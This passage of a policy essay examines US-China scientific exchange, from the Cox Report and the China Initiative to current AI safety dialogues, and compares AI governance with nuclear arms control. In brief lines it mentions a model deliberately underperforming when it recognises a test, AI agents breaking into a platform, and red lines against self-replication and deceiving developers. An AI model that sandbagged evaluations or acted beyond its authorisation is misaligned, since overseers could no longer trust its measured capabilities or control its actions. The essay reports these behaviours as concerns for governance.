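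The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously. It remained secret from 3 January 1999 until 25 May, when Congress published a version of nearly 900 pages. John Spratt, one of the Democrats, issued a statement strongly criticising the report the same day, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*.

The committee charged that CAEP's managers came to American laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence" (quoted in Di Capua, 1999, *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*). It also said that meetings helped China identify American weapons scientists as targets, and that the US government had never properly compared the risks of the exchanges with the benefits.

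| What the Cox committee alleged | What other reviews found |
|---|---|
| China stole design information on every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles | A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed espionage and said China had at least basic design information on several modern warheads, including the W-88 |
| China would use the information in its next generation of weapons | The panel thought China had probably used it to guide its own designs, and saw no effect yet on deployed forces |
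| Laboratory exchanges helped China obtain secrets | Stanford critics found no evidence that the lab-to-lab program had helped China's weapons program |
| Security at the laboratories was very poor | A presidential advisory board also found a dismal record at the Energy Department |

The intelligence agencies' assessment was more cautious than the committee's. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Critics Assail Contents of Report on China Spying*, the agencies had no evidence that China had obtained blueprints and could not tell how much it had learned from spies rather than from newspapers and conferences.

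Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, made the most detailed case against the allegations. They had personal reasons to defend the exchanges. Wolfgang Panofsky had started the CISAC talks with China, and Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the laboratories, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore.

Di Capua describes strict precautions that the Cox committee did not discuss. Washington approved every topic in advance. Chinese visitors could not enter classified areas, except the director's office for reasons of protocol. Americans going to China received security briefings, travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese.

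The Stanford group also argued that stolen designs were of limited use to a country that could no longer test. The argument is persuasive for anything China stole after July 1996, but the man in Taiwan delivered his information in 1995, when China was still testing smaller warheads. Hecker thinks it is impossible to tell from public information how much the stolen information helped.

The public learned of the affair mainly through the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked at Los Alamos. On 6 March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from the laboratory and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced Lee's dismissal. That December prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted information to an insecure computer and persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement.

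Prosecutors never charged Lee with giving secrets to China. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. Later that month the newspaper's editors admitted that they had not been sceptical enough of their government sources. Hecker, Lee's director for many years, thinks that "mishandling" understates how serious Lee's security violations were, but adds that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

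### The letter Washington would not write

The Chinese side pulled back first, telling the Americans in February 1999 that joint work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time. In May, NATO aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended almost all its nonproliferation talks with Washington until July 2000, according to *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001). The bombing may have prolonged the break, but it cannot explain postponements that began three months earlier.

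Hecker tried to revive the program in January 2004, when Hu Side told him in Beijing that he was in favour. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, had already written to propose it. But General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons program, set the condition that an official letter state that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial", though he did not ask for an apology.

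Brooks tried in 2005 and 2006, but he could get the Bush administration to agree only to "legal", not to "beneficial", because many officials still believed the Cox Report. He then told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it. Hu explained that they could not, because Chinese media had repeated the claim that China's bomb was based on stolen American secrets, and many people believed it, including friends and relatives of the scientists.

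The two sides also wanted different things from a new program. Hu said only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material protection and related subjects. He was more interested in joint basic science, partly because it would improve China's research at a lower cost. Hecker thought the United States would benefit too, but an already suspicious American official could have taken Hu's remark as a reason to refuse.

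Cooperation continued with China's civilian institutes. Americans helped protect radioactive material at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and in 2016 China opened a nuclear security training centre that the two governments had planned together. Hecker believes that some of these security improvements reached the weapons complex through the civilian institutes, but he cannot be sure, because the Americans had lost direct contact with it. China's weapons scientists had also begun working with Russian weapons laboratories in the early 1990s, and in 2020 CAEP's president wrote to two of those laboratories about their continuing cooperation.

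In the run-up to the 2015 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Pacific Forum reported that many Chinese still regarded the 1999 Cox Report as a serious obstacle. According to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), Hui Zhang proposed in 2014 resuming the exchanges with less sensitive subjects, but the program has never restarted.

### The China Initiative

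In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, saying that Chinese spies were now targeting research laboratories and universities as well as defence and intelligence agencies. The program covered hacking, trade secret theft and "research integrity" cases. In the research integrity cases, prosecutors accused scientists of hiding Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for American grants, but did not accuse most of them of stealing anything.

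MIT Technology Review counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, according to AAJA Voices, a publication of the Asian American Journalists Association. The law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021) gives the magazine's results for academics as of December 2021:

| Outcome of cases against academics | Number |
|---|---|
| Guilty plea or conviction | 6 |
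| Dismissal or acquittal | 7 |
| Still pending | 8 |

Prosecutors had therefore won 6 of the 13 cases that had ended, or 46 per cent, whereas about 90 per cent of federal defendants are normally convicted. Other counts differ. Three months earlier, the Los Angeles Times article *Why Trump's anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) had reported 12 prosecutions at academic institutions and four convictions, based on Justice Department figures. The department had never published a clear definition of a China Initiative case.

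Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first of the academics to go on trial. A 2011 law bars NASA from funding joint projects with China, and prosecutors said Hu had deceived the agency by concealing a part-time post at a Beijing university. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had investigated Hu as a possible spy on the basis of false information. The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and the judge acquitted Hu that September.

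The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Agents arrested him in January 2021, and he faced up to 20 years in prison, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. Prosecutors accused him of concealing Chinese connections from the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later, after the department told them he had not been required to report those connections. Chen called those 371 days "a living hell", according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

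Other prosecutions succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment program and failing to report income from China. Former officials told CBS News that the prosecutions were meant to deter academics from hiding ties that China could exploit. A government can reasonably want to know who else is paying the scientists it funds, but clearer disclosure forms or the withdrawal of a grant would often have served that purpose without a criminal trial.

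In February 2022 the Justice Department ended the program. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that the name and the grouping of cases had created a harmful perception of bias, but that he had found no decisions based on prejudice.

Prosecution statistics gave some reason for concern well before 2018. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, an analysis of court records in the Cardozo Law Review, used defendants' names to estimate their ancestry. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of those charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2009, and 52 per cent afterwards. The percentages alone don't show whether the increase came from bias, more theft on China's behalf, or both.

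Two surveys measured the effect on scientists. In 2021 Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists at American research universities. About 42 per cent of those of Chinese descent felt that the government had racially profiled them, compared with 9 per cent of the others. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues then surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent, and reported in 2023 that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and about 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

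People who were frightened or angry may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages could be too high. Scientists who thought about leaving also may not actually leave. But the gap between the two groups in the first survey is large, and prosecutors were charging people for ordinary-sounding omissions on forms, so many scientists very likely became more cautious about working with China.

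### How much theft, and through which channels?

Chinese economic espionage is well documented. *Department of Justice China-Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020), a list compiled by Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, includes the theft of trade secrets from General Electric. The Justice Department charged Chinese hackers with breaking into Westinghouse while the company was negotiating a legal transfer of reactor technology to China. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese technology companies.

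The FBI sees a much larger problem than the number of convictions suggests. In April 2021 its director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage investigations linked to the Chinese government. He had also warned that China used researchers and students as "non-traditional collectors". An open investigation does not prove theft, however, and the successful prosecutions mostly concern hackers and company employees. Ding, for example, took Google's files as an employee, so stopping a university seminar would not have protected them.

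Panofsky complained in his response to the Cox Report that the committee had counted the possible losses from scientific contact without weighing them against the gains. Wang gives the example of a physics program, started by T. D. Lee in 1979, that brought about a thousand Chinese graduate students to the United States over the next decade. Most of them stayed, and the country would have lost many of these scientists if it had treated every Chinese student as a likely spy.

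The two arguments are easier to reconcile in some fields than in others. An exchange on storing plutonium safely can exclude warhead designs, as the lab-to-lab program did. In AI, safety research can be harder to separate from work that advances capabilities, because studying how a model deceives people may also help researchers build a more capable one.

### What the rules mean for AI safety researchers

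Congress has continued to investigate joint research. In *Containment Breach*, the House Select Committee on China criticises extensive collaboration between researchers supported by the Energy Department and Chinese institutions. The committee argues that scientific openness depends on mutual trust and transparency, but that Chinese institutions have to serve the state's military and economic goals. Its broad definition of China's defence research base includes army bodies, arms makers, the security services and many universities, among them Beihang, which hosted the arms control summer symposium in 1996.

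Hecker wrote in July 2026 that this report sounded "alarmingly like the Cox Report". He agrees that the United States should protect technologies in which it leads, but thinks it should put more effort into staying ahead than into slowing China down.

Suppose an American AI safety institute offers a one-year fellowship to a researcher in Beijing. Apart from China's own limits on travel by AI experts, the main obstacle is the visa. A proclamation President Trump signed in May 2020 bars entry to graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian research for military purposes. The US government has not published a full list of these institutions, so while a Beihang graduate would probably be refused, someone from another university might not know until after applying.

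American policy can also change quickly, which makes it hard for institutes to plan fellowships a year ahead. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". Two weeks later, after trade talks with China, Trump said that Chinese students were welcome.

Once in the United States, the fellow could discuss published research freely. But American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country, so the institute might need a licence before sharing, for example, unpublished details of advanced chips. It could avoid needing most licences by giving the fellow work it intended to publish.

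A joint paper on how to detect deception in AI models would face fewer restrictions, because the export rules generally do not cover published research. An American author with a federal grant would have to disclose any Chinese appointments and funding. A 2022 law also bars members of what it calls "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federal research awards. An author with only private funding would usually be exempt from these requirements, though a university might impose its own.

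Some members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop Americans from developing AI with Chinese institutions, which could have covered a joint safety paper. Later that year the House included a measure in its annual defence bill to deny federal research money to scientists who had worked with certain Chinese institutions in the previous five years. The final law left the measure out, but American scientists who depend on federal grants now have to consider whether a paper that is legal today could cost them funding later.

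## AI safety experts in China and their dialogues with the West

An American institute that complies with all these rules still needs a Chinese partner. By late 2026 it has many options, including universities, state-backed laboratories, a private organisation in Beijing and the companies that build the models. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, and in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But the Chinese experts who know the models best have little authority, and the officials who negotiate know little about the technology. Zhu Guangya, who controlled the Chinese side of the nuclear talks in 1988, had both authority and technical knowledge.

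### Who works on AI safety

No Chinese agency both tests the most advanced AI models and has the power to act on the results. The Cyberspace Administration of China clears AI services for public release, the industry ministry works on technical standards, and other ministries handle research, planning and crime. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Washington. The US government's best testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

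| Group | Work on AI safety | Who pays | Tie to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University's two policy centres | Talks with foreigners, policy advice | State university, with private foundations funding some talks | The Foreign Ministry relies on their advice |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests models, studies their risks | Mostly the state | Its director leads an official standards group |
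| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research, work with the United Nations | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Part of a state academy |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents the field abroad | Apparently its members, most of them state bodies | No regulatory power |
| Concordia AI | Monitors models, publishes reports, brings experts together | Private social enterprise | No official role |
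| Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Build safeguards into their own models | Customers and investors | Need clearance to offer AI services |

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began work in February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), but it is a network of existing institutions. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the founding members include Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The network does not test models, though several members do. CAISI would therefore have to work out which member to deal with. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US export blacklist since 2025.

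Tsinghua has the closest links to diplomats. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is honorary dean of its Institute for AI International Governance. Xue Lan, the institute's founding dean, also chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs the talks with Brookings that produced the two AI glossaries.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has more technical expertise. In July 2025 it published, with Concordia, a plan for managing the risks of advanced AI, and it released results from its own tests. In March 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, chaired the first meeting of a state standards group on AI safety. His vice-chairs came from a police research institute, the national cyber emergency centre and two other official bodies, according to AI Safety in China. Foreigners who work with Zhou's laboratory therefore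 have an indirect link to the security services. That link could help ideas spread or make both governments nervous.

Concordia is the easiest of these groups for a foreigner to approach. Since July 2026 it has run an expanded version of its platform for monitoring the risks of leading models. The contents page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that in May the group reported improving safeguards against misuse but stagnant protection against loss of control. Chinese officials may not mind these priorities. *AI Safety in China* describes a long report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of advanced AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

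Chinese AI companies have been slow to keep their safety promises. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, signed the safety pledges made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledges, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of Chinese commitments that summer. There have been some signs of change since then. In October 2026, Concordia's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

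### Limits on travel and exports

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations. There was no formal ban, but those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned.

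Such briefings would also carry American arguments to Chinese officials, as the nightly reports to Zhu did in 1988. But researchers who know they will be interviewed when they return home will probably speak more carefully, and many will prefer not to go. It is therefore easier to meet in China or a third country, or to choose university scholars over company engineers.

Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to the best Chinese AI models. The Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks on this in June 2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak proprietary AI technology, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, which cites Reuters. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* recounts that in July, the heads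 of Chinese laboratories told visitors to the Shanghai conference that the government was not pressing them to stop publishing their models.

On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of technologies on the draft list must register in advance, according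 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A joint safety paper should therefore carry little legal risk once it is public, but work on an unreleased model may carry more. If a Shanghai laboratory wanted an American institute to check such a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, sending a copy to California might count as a restricted export, though letting the Americans question the model over the internet apparently would not. They could then see the model's answers, but not examine its internal workings or retrain it to see what a terrorist could make it do.

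### The unofficial dialogues

Concordia counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada and Andrew Yao from Tsinghua. They met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts five sessions by 2026.

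Each of these meetings lasts a few days and ends with a public statement that participants sign as individuals. In Beijing in March 2024, they listed "red lines" for AI systems: no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about whether it could do any of these things. Such statements show more clearly than CISAC's confidential talks did what Chinese scientists are willing to say in public, but they reveal little about what officials in China hear.

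The statements may have had some influence in China. Yao signed them, then helped convene CnAISDA and gave the keynote at its launch. The risk plan that the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia published in 2025 also uses red lines, and adds "yellow lines" as early warnings. In September 2025 an official Chinese standards committee issued version 2.0 of its AI safety framework, which covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. However, "red line" has long been a common phrase in Chinese policy, and by 2025 Chinese officials could have read about these dangers in many other places.

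The Brookings–Tsinghua talks, which began in 2019, deal mainly with AI in war. Former officials and policy scholars take part alongside technical experts, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, rather than either government, have paid for the talks. Besides the glossaries, their most likely effect on policy is the understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the United States had already adopted this rule for its own weapons in 2022, so at most the talks helped persuade China to state it.

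A former American official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gives most of the credit to official pressure. The Biden administration pushed hard to put AI on the leaders' agenda, and China at first gave it the "cold shoulder" because it resented export controls. Beijing later changed course. The former official thought it had realised that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead and that talking carried little risk. This is also a participant's account, and it includes little about what Chinese experts were telling their own government.

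Other dialogues include business people and younger scholars. In October 2025, former officials, scholars and business people met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, which also covered semiconductors. They agreed on recommendations to both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). CISS also works with the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP) on a group for younger scholars, according to NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026). CISS is the Chinese partner in at least two of these dialogues, so Americans probably meet fewer different Chinese experts than the number of dialogues suggests.

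Asia Society finds that US officials, including those from CAISI, the government's AI testing body, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats who wanted relief from export controls. Asia Society is more critical, saying both sides relied on generalists with neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. The Lima understanding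 followed six months later, but the two governments did not meet again to discuss AI risks for two years.

Chinese experts called for new talks before their government announced any. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed reviving the official dialogue, and at the Munich Security Conference in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Beijing may already have been open to the idea, since it had accepted such talks under Biden. The US position changed more, because the Trump administration had at first dismissed AI safety. In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and senior officials in both countries became more worried. This fits the view that governments enter talks when they see their own reasons to.

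Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Trump and Xi agreed on the new AI dialogue in Beijing in mid-May and that China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he expected talks within four to eight weeks, but four months passed before he announced that the dialogue had been established.

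That happened in New York on 20 September, after Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI talks alongside consultations on trade. Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless but attended the meeting anyway.

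By 26 September both governments had announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The United States called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November", while China said "in November". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

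Such a channel might help after an incident like the one that prompted the most discussion that summer. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If similar agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and which computers to disconnect, though Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them.

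Sun Chenghao of CISS told Lim and Kok (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026) that a US-China alert system for AI would not require the two countries to trust each other first. He suggested named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, and in 2023 the Chinese military did not take the US defence secretary's call about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Companies would probably be the first to notice an AI incident, but no role for them in the system had been announced.

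On 10 November Bessent said that the next round, in Shenzhen, would cover sharing testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying the two countries should guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

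AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent gave two versions of that promise in a single sentence, the first covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and the second only "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but might not break the second. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, mentioned a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

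### What Kimmel's 13 experts thought possible

Before the September summit, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 people which subjects an official AI dialogue could usefully take up. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues. Each person rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and on value in reducing serious risks. Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025).

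Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave better than even odds to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful on almost every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the highest-ranked topics were AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

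Thirteen people cannot support much more than that. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic 2 instead of 4, the group's average would have fallen by almost 0.3 points. Chance could produce much larger gaps between the groups. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95 per cent margin for the difference between the two averages is:

2.2 × √(1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 1.2 points

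So even a gap of a full point on one topic could be due to chance. The gap appeared on nearly every topic, but that adds little evidence because the same people rated them all, and one optimist would raise every score. Kimmel also recruited the former officials from his own professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals. No serving Chinese official took part, although what is feasible will depend partly on Beijing.

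The difference in outlook is still plausible. Former officials had watched Beijing suspend talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and had seen a 2015 agreement against commercial cyber theft fail, while people who take part in unofficial dialogues tend to believe in them. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two narrow subjects and publicly asking companies and researchers for advice, as Washington did before setting up its trade talks with China.

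### Where AI differs from the nuclear case

American foundations helped create the field of arms control in China by teaching it there, but Chinese AI scientists do not need a similar introduction to AI. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the Americans' largest partner since 2017. However, Americans working without foreign co-authors produce most AI safety research.

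This difference is smaller than it looks, because China's bomb designers didn't need physics lessons in 1988 either. They lacked practice in thinking about which limits their country could accept and how anyone would check them. Many AI scientists in both countries lack that practice too. A year at an American university might teach a Chinese engineer little about building models but a good deal about how governments bargain over risks. The engineer could also learn how the two countries' tests differ, which would be hard to find in published papers.

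In the nuclear case, the Americans could find the right people through Zhu. No one in Chinese AI has a comparable role. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but cannot direct the ministries in charge of industry, security or the armed forces. Yao and Zhou know the technology but have no authority to negotiate. He Lifeng has political rank, but he is responsible for the economy. Asia Society suggests that Americans watch whether Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing institute and has sat on a UN advisory body on AI, joins the Chinese team. His inclusion would be a sign that Beijing wanted technical talks.

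Much of the knowledge also belongs to companies, whereas China's bomb designers worked on weapons that their government owned. A safety engineer at DeepSeek or OpenAI must protect an employer's secrets from business rivals as well as foreign governments. CAISI can test models from several leading American laboratories under voluntary agreements, but Asia Society has found no equally close relationship between Chinese testers and Chinese companies.

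Companies have one advantage because they can act without a treaty. An engineer who learns at a conference how to stop a model from giving advice on nerve agents can add the safeguard at the next update, whereas a Chinese weapons scientist whom Garwin persuaded could only advise superiors. But competition limits what companies will do, because a safeguard that annoys customers or delays a release may help a rival.

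AI research is also far more open than nuclear weapons design. Chinese companies publish many of their models as "open weights", which anyone can download and run. An American laboratory can therefore test a leading Chinese model without visiting China or asking permission. Nuclear monitors had no comparable access, so exchanges on AI matter less for learning what published Chinese models can do, and more for learning how developers decide what to release and what they keep back.

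This openness may not last. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China may set stricter rules for some open models than for others. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, American testers could no longer examine the ones that worry them most. Openness also carries a risk, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it.

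The largest gap is in measurement. Seismologists estimated the yield of nuclear tests in kilotons, but AI testers have no comparable physical unit. They usually report how many tasks a model completes, and the result depends heavily on how they run the test.

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each of a set of hacking tasks on any attempt, it will complete about 20 per cent of them when the tester allows one attempt per task. With ten independent attempts, the chance that it fails a task every time is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent, so it will complete about 89 per cent. If an agreement banned the release of models that complete more than half of the tasks, one country's testers could approve this model while the other's rejected it. Better tools or more skilful instructions could also change the score. A model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose.

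The two countries could begin to narrow this gap by running the same tests on the same published model and comparing their scores. Seismologists used joint chemical explosions in Kazakhstan in 1987 for a similar purpose. Zhou has called for exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results, and Bessent has spoken of sharing methods. Comparing scores would show whether the two countries' testers agree, but not what a company's unpublished models can do.

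Some proposals would measure computing power instead. Kimmel describes Plan A, under which the United States and China would declare their computing resources and pause the training of advanced models by 2029. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how a model will behave. But Kimmel thinks Beijing may see such a deal as a hidden way to stop China's rise, and draws a comparison with its nuclear build-up, where China seems to prefer catching up to accepting limits while it is behind.

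In other respects, AI dialogues resemble the nuclear talks. Most of the Chinese experts whom foreigners meet work for state institutions, and their personal opinions are no easier to tell from approved ones than they were then. Political crises can still end a dialogue suddenly. Foreign money, however, probably matters less than it did in the 1990s, because Chinese laboratories and companies can pay for their own research, so American foundations can no longer expect a conference grant to buy them much access.

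### Suspicion in Washington and Beijing

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* therefore calls for a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls on chips. Others in Washington fear that China will use long talks to delay restrictions while its companies catch up. They can cite the nuclear tests that China hurried to finish during the test ban talks.

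But China did eventually stop testing. Talks also delay American measures only if Washington chooses to wait. So far it has not, and the administration is already doing roughly what McGuire recommends. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

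The fear that knowledge will leak is harder to answer in general, because the risk depends on the subject. A method for making a model refuse dangerous requests reveals little. Detailed instructions for bypassing refusals could help an attacker, and a careful account of how a model plans a cyberattack could help someone build a better weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements may be suitable for joint work. But even verification research could reveal secrets about data centres, much as warhead detectors could reveal a warhead's design.

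Supporters also argue that the United States learns from talking to China. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said in July that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is heading and where it succeeds or fails. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as adding that if Americans refused to talk, they would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese security official could quote it as a reason to keep scientists at home. The disagreement does not follow party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to talks but wanted to see the details.

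The main suspicion in Beijing is that Americans use safety as a cover for containment. Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules written by the United States alone. She also warns against using security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange.

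American conduct gives her some grounds for this. When Bessent announced the agreement on military AI, he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay that also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Chinese researchers have argued they cannot assess the safety of American models without access to them, and many in Washington interpret this as a request for the technology. Beijing has built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy.

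Americans can answer that much of the concern about safety comes from within China. China's framework lists loss of control and weapons misuse among the risks, and Yao signed the red lines in his own name. Chinese banks and hospitals run software with the same kinds of weaknesses as American ones, and a terrorist who used AI to design a virus could not confine it to one country. Washington would be more convincing if it kept chip controls in the economic talks, as Kimmel advises, and offered China the same incident reports and test methods it asked for. The two countries could then exchange warnings about biological misuse without China accepting permanent second place in AI or the United States selling it better chips.
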